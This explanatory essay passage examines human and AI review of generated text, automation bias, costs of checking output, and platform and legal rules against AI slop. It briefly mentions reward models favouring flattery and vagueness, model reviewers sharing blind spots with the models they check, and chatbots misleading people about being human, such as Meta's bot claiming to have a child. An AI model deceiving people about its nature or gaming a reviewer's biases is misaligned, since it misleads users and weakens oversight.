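Reviewers catch errors more easily when they witnessed what the text describes. A doctor who has just seen a patient with pain in the left knee can notice if the note says the right. *For the record*, an overview of research on automatic note-taking in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Omissions are still hard to catch, because the doctor has to notice something that isn't on the page. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft, so a doctor with 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing.

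Editing can use up all the time that the draft saved. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In real clinics, staff seldom used the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they did use. The drafts were longer than clinicians' own replies and did not consistently save time, though many clinicians felt less burdened. The saving works out as follows:

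Time saved per message = (share of drafts used × time to write a reply) − time spent reading and correcting the draft

Suppose a doctor takes 4 minutes to write a reply herself. If she spends an average of 2 minutes on each draft and uses half of them, she saves no time.

Some raw drafts are already good. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes an experiment in which 49 healthcare professionals judged ten replies by GPT-3.5 and ten by doctors. They rated the AI's replies as more readable and empathetic, with no statistically significant difference in accuracy. Ten replies of each kind are too few to reveal a modest difference, and far too few to include the rare, dangerous mistakes that are the main reason to have a doctor read replies first.

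### Why reviewers miss mistakes

People often accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, a tendency called automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises decades of research on it. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they overlook a problem that the machine did not flag. For example, an editor might replace a correct date with a model's wrong one, or miss a false quotation because her fact-checking software had not marked it.

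According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the design of the software and whether the person has to account for the decision. People who like mental shortcuts are especially prone to it. The report also cites a study in which writing with a chatbot shifted both the opinions in the text and the writers' own opinions toward those the model had suggested. An editor whose draft calls a café cosy may therefore remember it as cosier than it was.

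Reviewers also miss more when they are short of time, overloaded or new to the subject, as *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) notes. Suppose a publisher goes from 100 articles a week to 1,000 but still pays for 25 hours of review. The time per article falls from 15 minutes to a minute and a half. Reading an 871-word article at 240 words a minute takes more than three and a half minutes, so the reviewer can only skim, though the publisher can still truthfully claim that a person looked at every article.

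Better models may make the reviewer's job more tedious. If one article in ten contains a serious error, a reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each will come across one every two and a half hours on average. If one in a hundred does, the gap grows to 25 hours, and she could easily stop paying attention long before then.

*Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people show less automation bias if they have to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's answer. A support agent could write down what she believes the refund rule is before opening the suggested reply. But she would then do most of the work herself, which removes much of the reason for using AI. Explanations from the AI can make over-reliance worse, unless checking the answer is easy compared with working it out from scratch. A link to the exact paragraph of the refund policy makes checking easy, but a page of confident reasoning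 may not.

### Three failed checks

On 31 October 2024, crowds lined the streets of central Dublin for a Halloween parade that a website called My Spirit Halloween had listed but nobody had organised. According to Futurism, Ciarán O'Connor, a researcher at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, concluded that somebody had probably set up the site to earn advertising money. He found AI-generated text, Facebook pages promoting the parade, and real photographs from earlier parades by the performance company Macnas.

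The site claimed to have human reviewers. The Irish Post reports that its owner said writers "humanized" the articles and put AI's share of the work at 10 or 20 percent. O'Connor says that the owner admitted to at least 30 percent, and that the four writers on the site's "about" page appeared to be fake. The owner blamed the mistake on a writer who had reused details from a previous year's event. If this is true, a person introduced the mistake, and the people who made the text sound human never checked whether the parade was happening. A call to Macnas or the city council would have settled it. Irish America (2024) reports that the owner also complained that nobody in Ireland had alerted the site, which amounts to expecting readers to do the checking.

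In June 2026 Bill Oliver, a Progressive Conservative member of the provincial legislature in New Brunswick, Canada, read an AI-drafted speech aloud, word for word, without noticing at first that nobody had deleted the chatbot's remarks to its user. He spoke for about 34 minutes, going by the times that the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1607* (2026) gives for the official recording. Twenty minutes in, he told his colleagues that what followed was a more natural version of the section. Six minutes later he read out, "Here's a more developed and flowing version of the same section." He stopped only when he came to a third such remark, according to Lowering the Bar's *How Many Times Do I Have to Tell You?*.

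Oliver confirmed to CBC that he had used AI to prepare the speech (*MLA under scrutiny after reading AI-written speech in New Brunswick Legislature*, 2026). He said the "AI prompts were not removed" when he printed the final version, but didn't say who should have removed them. That was his responsibility because he was giving the speech, even if others had helped with it. He would probably have caught the leftover AI remarks by reading the speech through once beforehand, and even a search for "Here's a" would have found them. The remarks were harmless in themselves, but a false figure about energy, his subject that day, would have been harder to notice. Megan Mitton, a Green member, complained that the speech was dull and that its length had kept the legislature from more important work.

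Professionals with plenty of time can fail in the same way. A group in Newfoundland and Labrador spent 18 months on the Education Accord, a plan with 110 recommendations for the province's schools and colleges. The plan cites at least 15 sources that do not exist, according to The Independent's *PCs ‘not prioritizing’ review of AI policies following Education Accord scandal*. A minister called it "preposterous" to think that anyone would have had AI generate a document with 450 citations. Generated text often cites invented sources, but the false citations do not prove that anyone used AI here.

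Whether a person or an AI wrote the citations, the authors should have checked them before the plan was published on its official website. Checking all 450 at two minutes each would have taken 15 hours. Checking just 20 at random would have given them about an even chance of finding at least one of the 15 false ones, and checking 60 would have raised that chance to nearly 90 percent. When several people contribute to a long report, each can easily assume that somebody else is checking the citations. The plan was taken off the website while the department corrected it.

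### How much should a publisher review?

Suppose a publisher has 1,000 items, 100 of which contain a serious error. Review takes 15 minutes an item and costs $40 an hour, and reviewers catch and fix 80 percent of the errors in the items they read. A program or rule flags 200 items as risky, for instance because they mention medicine or money. In the table, these flagged items contain 70 of the 100 errors.

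| Plan | Hours | Cost | Errors caught | Errors left | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | $0 | 0 | 100 | – |
| Random tenth | 25 | $1,000 | 8 | 92 | $125 |
| Flagged fifth | 50 | $2,000 | 56 | 44 | $36 |
| Flagged fifth, plus 100 of the rest at random | 75 | $3,000 | 59 | 41 | $51 |
| Everything | 250 | $10,000 | 80 | 20 | $125 |

Reviewing the flagged items catches errors at less than a third of the cost of reviewing everything. Going on to read the other 800 items takes another 200 hours and catches 24 more errors, at $333 each. That would be absurd for a list of film recommendations and cheap for instructions on drug doses. In general, reviewing an item is worth the cost when:

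Chance of an error × catch rate × harm from the error > cost of review

If the chance of an error is 10 percent and reviewers catch 80 percent of errors, $10 of review is worth it when an error would do more than $125 of harm. If a better model cuts the chance of an error to 1 percent, the harm has to exceed $1,250.

Reviewing a random tenth of the items removes few errors, but it lets the publisher estimate how many there are. If reviewers find 8 errors in 100 items and catch 80 percent of them, the true error rate is probably about 10 percent, though with such a small sample it could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 19 percent. Even this rough estimate is enough to justify holding back the whole batch and fixing the prompt, which may prevent more errors than any of the plans in the table would catch.

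Flagging gives no such estimate, because nobody checks the unflagged items. The combined plan provides one by checking a sample of 100 of them. The sample should contain about three errors, and if it contains 15, the flagging does not work. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a clinic's 2024 pilot that used a similar approach. Thirty-one physicians used AI to help write 7,545 notes and formally assessed 356 of them, or 4.7 percent. They looked for omissions, hallucinations, other false inclusions and bias. They also rated each error by how much it could hurt the patient if nobody corrected it, which distinguishes a missing allergy from a misspelt street name in a way that a simple count would not.

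All these plans assume that a reviewer keeps catching 80 percent of errors. If she instead rushes through all 1,000 items at 5 minutes each and catches only 40 percent, she works 83 hours and leaves 60 errors. Reading only the flagged fifth properly would take 50 hours and leave 44 errors.

A publisher can measure the catch rate by planting errors. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tests AI reviewers this way, by changing a number in a paper's abstract to contradict the results, reversing a conclusion, or rewriting the description of a figure so that it no longer matches. The same method works on human reviewers, though the publisher has to remove any planted errors they miss. If they catch 16 of 20, their catch rate is probably between about 60 and 90 percent.

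### Models that check other models

AI review costs far less than human review. At the Fable 5.2 price given earlier, a 1,000-token critique costs 4 cents, plus a charge for the text the model reads. Critiquing all 1,000 items would cost $40 plus that charge, compared with $10,000 for human reviewers. A publisher could easily afford to have every item critiqued, and skipping this check would be hard to excuse if it caught even a few errors.

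How many errors a model reviewer catches depends on the task. Models can confirm that a court case exists, but they missed most of the texts that the copy-editors called slop. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* also cites work by Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) on reward models, which score other models' output during training. Reward models put too much weight on superficial features such as length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A model reviewer with the same bias would tend to favour the kind of text that models already write, including its own.

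Models can also share blind spots. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, and 50 of them come from false information that the reviewing model also learned. The reviewer catches none of those and 80 percent of the rest, so 60 errors remain. A second reviewer of the same kind catches 8 more, but adding more such reviewers can't bring the total below 50. A person who checks facts by telephone, or a program that looks them up in a reliable database, could catch the shared errors. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) cites research on correlated errors, including a paper titled "Great models think alike and this undermines AI oversight".

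AI reviewers may also over-rely on their tools. *Trusting the Tool* examines models that use a scanning program to search code for security flaws, and tests whether they accept the program's assurances too readily. It tries remedies similar to those used for people, such as making the model commit to an answer before it sees the program's.

*AutoAnalysis*, the 2026 study of people working with AI, is a good example of how to combine human and AI checks. AI agents screened 15,495 records, judged which papers qualified and extracted the numbers. The researchers then checked a sample of 30 papers at each step, and had a model from a different family check a larger sample. The two sets of models mostly agreed. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that models from different families may make similar errors and that the human checks were small. Even if the researchers had found no errors in the 30 papers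 at one step, the error rate there could still be about 10 percent. But screening the records by hand at two minutes each would have taken over 500 hours, and the agents can repeat the work whenever new studies appear.

AI review can also pass for human review. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* cites an estimate by the AI-detection company Pangram that AI generated 21 percent of the reviews at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Researchers who received such a review could have generated one themselves.

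### Should a person have to review everything?

The case for human oversight is strongest where mistakes do serious harm and the people affected can't easily spot them. For example, a patient usually can't tell that a medical note leaves out her allergy. A reviewer may know things that no model can look up, and a reviewer whose name is on the work has a reason to look for mistakes. Someone also has to be able to stop a faulty system, apologise and pay compensation, even if the model makes fewer mistakes than the reviewer.

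But an organisation can be responsible for a system without reading everything it produces. Nobody needs to approve each machine-translated menu or birthday poem suggestion, because the user notices a mistake at once and loses almost nothing. Requiring review there would mostly stop people from providing useful, inexpensive services. In other cases review comes too late to help, as with earthquake alerts, or makes the result less accurate, as with the fake hotel reviews. The organisation can still test the system in advance, sample its output, and read complaints.

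Requiring review of everything can also backfire by making readers less careful. Suppose an unreviewed site has 100 serious errors and its readers are suspicious enough to catch half of them, so 50 mislead somebody. Suppose the site then adds the line "Reviewed by our editors", and readers catch only a tenth.

| Review behind the line | Errors published | Errors that mislead readers |
|---|---|---|
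| None, and no such line | 100 | 50 |
| Skimming, which catches 20% | 80 | 72 |
| Careful review, which catches 80% | 20 | 18 |

In this example, careful review prevents almost two-thirds of the harm, while skimming leads to more harm than no review. The numbers are invented, but the danger is real whenever a rule requires a reviewer's signature but doesn't measure mistakes. European Union law, for instance, exempts some AI-generated text from labelling if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility, which gives publishers a reason to claim review regardless of its quality.

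A better requirement would let organisations choose how to check low-stakes output, as long as they measure how often it is wrong. For high-stakes output, it would also require a named reviewer with relevant knowledge, enough time for each item and the authority to reject it. My Spirit Halloween would have failed the knowledge requirement, since nobody who worked on the listing seems to have known whether there was a parade.

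## Which rules and platform policies reduce unchecked output?

Platforms can greatly reduce how much slop people see by not recommending it, but there is little evidence that any rule has led producers to make less of it. Generation is so cheap that a producer can lose most of an item's income and still profit.

In the earlier example, 1,000 unreviewed articles earned $500 and cost $10 to generate. The table shows how a few measures would affect that profit.

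| Measure | Profit on 1,000 unreviewed articles |
|---|---|
| None | $490 |
| Platform withholds payment for half of them | $240 |
| Platform withholds payment for nine in ten | $40 |
| Fee of 10 cents per article | $390 |
| Fee of 50 cents per article | −$10 |

A platform that withholds payment for unchecked articles would have to catch 98 percent of them to remove the profit. A fee of 50 cents per article would remove the profit without the platform having to catch any, and it would add only 5 percent to the cost of an article that received $10 worth of review.

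### Paying less for it

In July 2025 YouTube renamed its "repetitious content" rule "inauthentic content" and clarified that it covers mass-produced videos. AI content made with generic templates, without the creator's own insights, can't earn money. YouTube's reviewers can't check every video, so they may concentrate on a channel's most viewed and newest ones. But if they find a violation, the whole channel can lose its income, including what it earns from the few popular videos that pay for the rest.

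By January 2026, 16 of the 100 most-subscribed slop channels had disappeared or lost all their videos, according to Kapwing figures reported by Net Influencer. Together they had 4.7 billion views and estimated earnings of $9.8 million a year, or about $610,000 each. If all 16 were among the 278 slop channels in Kapwing's earlier count, they accounted for about 7.5 percent of that group's views. Tubefilter (2026) found that slop videos were still prevalent after the removals.

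DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a highly automated network that was still posting in January 2026, six months after YouTube clarified its rule. Some of its video descriptions contained a chatbot's suggestions for further edits, so anyone who looked could have seen that nobody was checking the output. YouTube may have stopped paying some of these channels without removing them.

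Producers can get round a ban on one channel by opening another. Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, describe a system that targets groups of accounts rather than single channels. It identifies accounts that probably have the same operator and terminates the whole group if enough of them use the same template. In six months it terminated 50,000 groups with 130,000 channels on a major video platform. The researchers published the work through Google, but Google doesn't always confirm where it uses such systems, as Fstoppers' *How a Google Machine Terminated 130,000 AI Slop YouTube Channels* points out.

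Automation also halved the number of human reviews and saved about 83 hours. If that is the total for the six months, the remaining reviews also took about 83 hours, or six seconds for each group terminated, which is too short for reviewers to have looked closely at most of them.

YouTube rewrote its guidance in July 2026, though a spokesperson quoted by Tubefilter said that "this is not a new policy". TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026) lists three kinds of content that can't earn money: generic or repetitive videos, "off-putting" videos such as those built around animals in distress, and AI personas that discuss sensitive subjects like health and finance. The animal videos are ineligible even if they were made without AI. Matt Halprin, YouTube's head of trust and safety, said viewers find them off-putting and may not come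 back to the channel, "or maybe even the platform".

Music services mostly limit recommendations of AI songs. Deezer began excluding them from its recommendations in 2025, and they get few real plays. But AI uploads still rose about ninefold between January 2025 and the summer of 2026, according to StereoNET. A likely reason is that fraudsters use fake listeners, so they don't need recommendations. Deezer withholds royalties from the fake plays it detects, and in July it announced that it would also delete AI songs used for fraud (*AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads*, 2026).

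Spotify's spam filter checks how uploaders behave, so Spotify doesn't have to determine whether a song is AI-generated. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ ‘spammy tracks’*, the filter looks for mass uploads, duplicates with altered details, and tracks just over 30 seconds long, which are made to collect royalties from as many plays as possible. Spotify stops recommending the tracks it flags. Uploaders can respond by making longer songs and spreading them over more accounts.

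In *Spotify removes 75m spammy sludge AI tracks*, Lee reported in September 2025 that Spotify had removed over 75 million spam tracks in a year. News articles in 2026 presented the same number as new, so we can't use it to judge whether the problem is growing.

YouTube's rule on AI music, from December 2026, excludes fully AI tracks from its subscription payouts. Hutchinson quotes the company as saying that this "keeps more of what fans pay going to human artists". He expects questions about where YouTube draws the line. For example, someone who sings over a generated song might still get paid.

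### Making submissions cost more

Amazon has limited self-publishers to three new Kindle titles a day since September 2023. One account can still publish over 1,000 books a year, more than any author could write or even read carefully. The limit stops someone from uploading hundreds of books in an afternoon, but a person with ten accounts can publish 30 a day.

Caps work better when it's hard to pose as several people. The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, accepts no more than six grant applications a year from one lead researcher. It introduced the cap in 2025 after one researcher submitted more than 40 in a single round, and it suspected that AI had written some of the applications it received. A scientist can't easily get round the cap, because each application names a real person and institution.

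Fees can also discourage bulk submissions without setting a fixed limit. For its 2026 meeting, the AI conference IJCAI charged $100 a paper, but waived the fee if none of the authors had another submission. Under this rule, most authors with one good paper pay nothing, but someone who generates 20 has to pay for them.

A refundable deposit could be fairer still, though it would be harder on people with low pay. Suppose the maintainers of a free program asked for $20 with each security report and returned it if the report was worth reading. Someone whose reports are worth reading 90 percent of the time would lose an average of $2 per report, and someone whose reports are worth reading 5 percent of the time would lose $19. The $20 is half an hour's pay for some people and ten hours' pay for someone who earns $2 an hour. curl's maintainers instead stopped offering rewards for security reports,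 which removed a reason to send bad ones without shutting anyone out.

### Refusing it

Since August 2025, administrators of the English Wikipedia have been able to delete a page without the usual week of discussion if it is clearly the unreviewed output of a language model. They look for remarks addressed to the chatbot's user and for references that don't exist or make no sense.

These are signs that nobody checked the page, so a producer who wants to avoid deletion has to do some of the missing review. But a script can also delete the leftover remarks, and a page that cites real but irrelevant sources is harder to catch.

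In March 2026 Wikipedia's editors went further and banned the use of language models to generate or rewrite article text. They can still use a model to suggest small corrections to their own writing or to help with translation, as long as they check the result. The ban covers more than slop, since it also applies to text that an expert has generated and carefully checked. There is a reasonable case for this, because volunteers may need hours to compare a generated article with its sources, and they can't tell from the text whether its author has already checked it. However, editors can easily break the rule unnoticed if they remove the obvious signs of generated text.

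Tidal will ban fully AI-generated music from 9 December 2026 and expects to delete 29 million tracks (Bonifacic, 2026, *Tidal is banning AI-generated music entirely*). AI songs had passed 43 percent of uploads (Houghton, 2026, *TIDAL Bans 100% AI Music, Deleting 29 Million Tracks*). The ban will remove songs that Deezer would keep but not recommend. As with YouTube's rule, though, it covers only entirely AI-generated music, which gives uploaders a reason to add a little human work.

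### Asking users

LinkedIn added a "Seems like AI slop" option to its posts on 30 July 2026. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button* that more than a million people used it in the first two weeks. They make up less than 0.1 percent of LinkedIn's 1.3 billion registered users.

LinkedIn uses reports from its "seems like AI slop" button to adjust what people see and to improve its detection software. It also tells authors when several readers have flagged their posts, which could help someone who hadn't realised how a generated post came across. LinkedIn had blocked billions of attempts to post automated comments in the preceding months, according to *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). It also withdrew its "enhance your post" tool, which had used AI to rewrite people's posts.

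LinkedIn says that views of what it classifies as slop fell by 40 percent. TechSpot points out that this doesn't show whether people are posting less of it. The figure also leaves out slop that LinkedIn doesn't recognise, so it doesn't fully show what readers see. For example, if slop gets 100 views and LinkedIn recognises the posts behind 50 of them, cutting those 50 views to 30 lets it report a 40 percent fall, but total views of slop fall by only 20 percent.

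People could also use the button to flag posts by someone they dislike. According to ContentGrip's *LinkedIn says 1M users flagged “AI slop” posts in two weeks*, LinkedIn has safeguards against this and presents the button as a way to shape one's own feed rather than punish authors.

YouTube has tested a survey that asks viewers to rate slop on a five-point scale. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reports concerns that the answers may be inaccurate and that Google may use them to train its own video models. If it did, the survey might help Google make slop that viewers find harder to recognise.

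### Labels, and the exemption for reviewed text

The main EU law on labelling AI content is Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026.

- Companies that supply chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious.
- Companies that supply generative models must mark the output in a way that software can detect. This includes text.
- Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake, meaning a realistic imitation of real people, places or events, must disclose it.
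- Professional publishers who use AI to write about matters of public interest, such as news, must say so. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text or it has gone through editorial control, and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it.

Exempting reviewed text from labeling is sensible because it treats checked articles differently from unchecked ones. But it gives publishers only a weak reason to pay for review, since adding a label costs almost nothing and falsely claiming to have reviewed the article costs even less. At $5 per 1,000 views, an article with 10,000 views earns $50, so a label would have to drive away a fifth of those readers to make $10 of review worthwhile.

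Article 50 does not specify what counts as proof of review. A signature is weak evidence because reviewers can sign after only skimming, as the previous section showed. Better evidence would be a record of who checked each article, when they opened and approved it, and what they changed. Sixty articles approved in an hour would be a clear sign of skimming. Publishers can forge such records, so an inspector could also pick a few articles and ask the reviewer how they confirmed particular facts. Twenty false quotations in a supposedly reviewed article would strongly suggest that nobody read it, though a single one wouldn't prove that.

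Authorities can fine violators up to €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms. They first have to find the publisher, which is hard when a site is anonymous. The French sites may be easier to police than their number suggests, because a small group of operators launched most of them.

California's AI Transparency Act covers companies whose generative systems have over a million monthly users. They must put hidden information about a file's origin into generated images, video and audio, let users add a visible label, and offer a free tool for detecting their own output. Legislators postponed the law's start date to match Article 50's. The law leaves out text, so it doesn't affect generated articles, reviews or memos. It has no exemption for human review because it regulates the company that made the model, not the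 person who decides to publish.

Since May 2026, YouTube has automatically labelled videos when it detects significant photorealistic AI use that the creator hasn't disclosed. Creators can usually change the label themselves, which lets them correct mistakes but also lets dishonest creators remove accurate labels. They can't change it if they used YouTube's own AI tools or if the file contains data showing that it is fully AI-generated.

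Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube will now automatically detect and label AI videos* reports that Spotify relies on musicians and their distributors to disclose AI use, and that it admits "the absence of a credit doesn’t mean AI wasn’t used". Spotify thinks it can tell more clearly whether an artist's profile represents a real person, according to Fortune (2026). This would help with cases like the Velvet Sundown, an invented band that became popular in 2025 with AI-generated photographs of its members.

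### Knowing it is a machine, and reaching a person

Article 50 of the EU AI Act would require a company like Cursor to tell European customers that "Sam" is a bot. It would have made little difference to Meta's bot, which was already labeled as AI when it claimed to have a child in a New York parents' group. Since 2019, California has had a narrower law that bans bots from misleading people about being artificial in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

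Other laws cover cases where the bot can't help. Spain's customer-service law, passed in December 2025, prohibits companies from offering only automated service and lets customers ask for a person. It covers large companies and suppliers of basic services such as energy, water and telephone lines. These businesses must answer 95 percent of calls within three minutes on average. They have until 28 December 2026 to adapt, so it's too early to measure the effect.

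Since June 2026, EU rules have also let people buying financial services online ask for a human when the seller uses a chatbot. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a bill US senators introduced in July 2025, would make companies disclose that they are using AI and, on request, transfer callers to a person in the United States. The bill lapses on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Giving customers a right to reach a person costs much less than reviewing every reply. If a tenth of the 2.3 million chats that Klarna's bot handled in its first month had each needed ten minutes with a human agent, the work would have taken about 240 agents, half as many as reviewing every chat for two minutes. But companies can technically comply while hiding the option, or by connecting customers to staff who don't solve the problem, as happened to Jake Moffatt.

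### Objections

AI labels describe how something was made, not whether it is good, so a reader could wrongly distrust a careful translation made with AI or trust a careless human article. Labels may also affect how people hear music. Music Business Worldwide cites a study in which listeners engaged less deeply with human compositions labelled as AI-generated. Still, some people may want to know whether AI was used for reasons other than quality, such as supporting human musicians. For everyone else, "nobody has checked this" would be a more useful label than "made with AI", but few publishers would use it voluntarily.

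Using detectors to enforce rules can also harm honest people. If 0.5 percent of the 29 million tracks Tidal plans to delete were made by humans, it would delete 145,000 human-made tracks by mistake. Liu and colleagues' system has an overturn rate below 1 percent, but Fstoppers notes that this counts only people who appealed and won, and that 1 percent of 50,000 groups would be 500. Media companies that share templates and schedules among their channels can look like slop networks. Constantin reports that YouTube's measures have also hurt "faceless" creators, who make their videos themselves but never appear in them.

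These mistakes are a good reason to match the penalty to the evidence. If a detector flags a song, a platform could stop recommending it without further evidence, since that is easy to reverse. Before deleting the song or closing an account, the platform should have other evidence, such as fake plays, and allow an appeal to a person who understands the case.

Critics also doubt that platforms will enforce rules against content that earns them money. A campaigner quoted by Fortune accuses YouTube of "essentially investing in harming babies" through its stake in the children's media company Animaj. YouTube replies that the 15 channels in The New York Times' investigation were not on YouTube Kids, and that it removed videos that broke its child safety rules. Its chief executive, Neal Mohan, made fighting slop a priority for 2026, according to Bloomberg's *YouTube CEO Says Battling ‘AI Slop’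 Top a Priority in 2026* (2026). Halprin's remark about viewers leaving suggests that YouTube has a commercial reason to act, but only against slop that drives people away. Outside researchers would need data on views and payments to check whether YouTube is acting.

Broad rules could also suppress satire and amateur work. Article 50 of the EU AI Act partly avoids this because it doesn't apply to personal, non-professional use. Obviously satirical or artistic deepfakes need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work.

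Payment rules can hurt amateurs even when they don't target AI. From February 2027, YouTube will share revenue from Shorts only with creators who have had 10 million qualified views in the past 90 days, or about 111,000 a day. A teacher with 20,000 loyal viewers a day can't reach that number, but a slop producer can with one big hit. Minimum view counts deny money to producers whose videos all fail, but they reward the same skill at attracting attention that made Shrimp Jesus successful.
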